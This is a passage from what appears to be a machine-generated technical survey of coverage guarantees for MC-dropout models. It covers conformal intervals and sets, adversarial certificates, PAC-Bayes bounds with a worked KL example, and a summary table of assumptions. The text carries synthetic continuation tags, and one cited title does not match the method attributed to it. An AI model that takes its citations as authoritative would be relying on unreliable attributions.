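*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) builds its interval from quantiles of the passes instead of a multiple of the standard deviation, and widens it until it covers enough of the held-out examples. This can fail when the passes agree too closely. The widest such interval runs from the lowest pass to the highest, so if the right answer lies outside that range too often, no choice of quantiles covers enough examples.

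For a classifier, the output is a set of classes instead of an interval, and the score can be one minus the probability of the true class. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the size of these sets with the entropy of the mean prediction over 50 MC-dropout passes. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is divided among the classes. The sets grew as the entropy rose, so the two measures of uncertainty broadly agreed.

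The guarantee is an average over examples, so it can hold even if the intervals often miss the right answer in one region, as can happen when the variance is convex. Suppose 90% of inputs come from the two clusters, where the errors are normally distributed and $\sigma$ is correct. The other 10% come from the gap, where the errors are ten times as large as $\sigma$ implies. For 90% coverage overall, $q$ must be about 2.32. The intervals then contain the right answer for 98% of inputs from the clusters but only 18% of those from the gap.

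An attacker could submit only inputs from the gap, or lower the spread directly, as Ledda and colleagues did. The new example would then not be exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee would not apply.

For classifiers, a certificate can restore the coverage guarantee against small changes to the input. Suppose an attacker moves a genuine example by at most $\epsilon$. The system computes a proved upper bound on each class's mean probability over all inputs within $\epsilon$ of the one it receives, and includes every class whose bound reaches the conformal threshold. The original example is one of those inputs, so whenever the ordinary conformal rule would have included the true class for the original example, this system includes it too. Coverage therefore stays at least $1-\alpha$. With a fixed set of masks, setting the threshold doesn't require estimating an exact average. Loose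 bounds make the sets larger, and useless bounds would put every class in every set.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds the error of a randomly chosen model on new data. The user fixes a *prior* $P$, which can be any distribution over models, before seeing the data, and can choose any distribution as the *posterior* $Q$ afterwards. Neither has to be correct in the Bayesian sense, so the dropout distribution can serve as $Q$ without being close to a true posterior.

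Let $L(Q)$ be the average loss of a model drawn from $Q$ on new examples, and $\hat L(Q)$ its average loss on $n$ training examples, with losses between 0 and 1. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, gives the following bound for any $\lambda>1/2$ fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, every $Q$ satisfies

$$L(Q)\le\frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}}\Big(\hat L(Q)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)\Big).$$

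The KL term is the price of fitting the data. With pure masks and a smooth prior it would be infinite, the same difficulty that Hron and colleagues describe. McAllester avoids this by adding Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every weight that the mask keeps. The prior uses the same masks and noise, centred on zero instead of on the trained weights $\Theta$. A dropped weight then looks the same under both distributions and adds nothing to the KL term. A kept weight adds $\Theta_i^2/2$, which gives

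$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac p2\,\|\Theta\|^2.$$

If a network has 10,000 weights of size 1 and a keep probability of 0.5, the KL term is 2,500. With 50,000 training examples, $\lambda=2$, $\delta=0.05$ and a training error of 5%, the bound on the error on new data is 20%. With a million such weights, the KL term is 250,000 and the bound is above 100%, so it is useless.

For ordinary masks without noise, an engineer can train the weights on one dataset and compute the bound on another. The dropout distribution is then fixed before the second dataset is used, so it can be both prior and posterior. This makes the KL term zero and the bound essentially a held-out test.

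In *MAGDrop*, Safder and Kim (2025) combine separate datasets with a smaller random component. They train a 13-layer network on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, then let the last layer's weights vary randomly in only 50 directions. This reduces the KL term from about 8,625 to 10.8. At 90% confidence, the error bound falls from 44.4% to 18.8%. The random networks' measured error is 17.1%. The noise is Gaussian, so the result doesn't cover Bernoulli masks.

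These bounds concern the average error of single random networks, not the error of their average prediction. To bound the second error as well, we can change the loss to one minus the probability of the true class. Whenever the average prediction is wrong, the average loss on that example is then at least one half, so the error rate of the average prediction is at most twice $L(Q)$.

PAC-Bayes bounds don't cover worst-case inputs either, since $L(Q)$ averages over new examples from the same source as the data. The loss can account for an attacker, for instance if it equals 1 whenever a sampled network fails anywhere within $\epsilon$ of an example. The bound then limits the average of $1-P_{\text{net}}$ over new examples, but some examples can still have no robustness.

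### The guarantees side by side

In the table, "same source" means that new inputs come from the same distribution as the data behind the guarantee.

| Guarantee | What is random | Which inputs it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the mean prediction | Masks, averaged exactly | Every input in the region | The stated dropout distribution is the one in use |
| The same certificate with Hoeffding's inequality | The $T$ masks of a future run | Any input in the region chosen without knowledge of the masks | Fresh, independent masks |
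| Verification of a fixed set of masks | Nothing | Every input in the region | The system uses exactly those masks |
| Verification of sampled networks | The masks drawn for the check | Every input in the region, for a stated share of masks | Independent masks and a sound verifier |
| Held-out test | Test examples and masks | New inputs from the same source, on average | Independent test examples |
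| Conformal prediction | Calibration examples, the new example and masks | New inputs from the same source, on average | Exchangeable examples |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Training examples | New inputs from the same source, on average | Independent examples, a bounded loss and a prior fixed in advance |
| Bayesian reading of the spread | Weights, given the data | Any input | A suitable model and prior, and masks that approximate the posterior |
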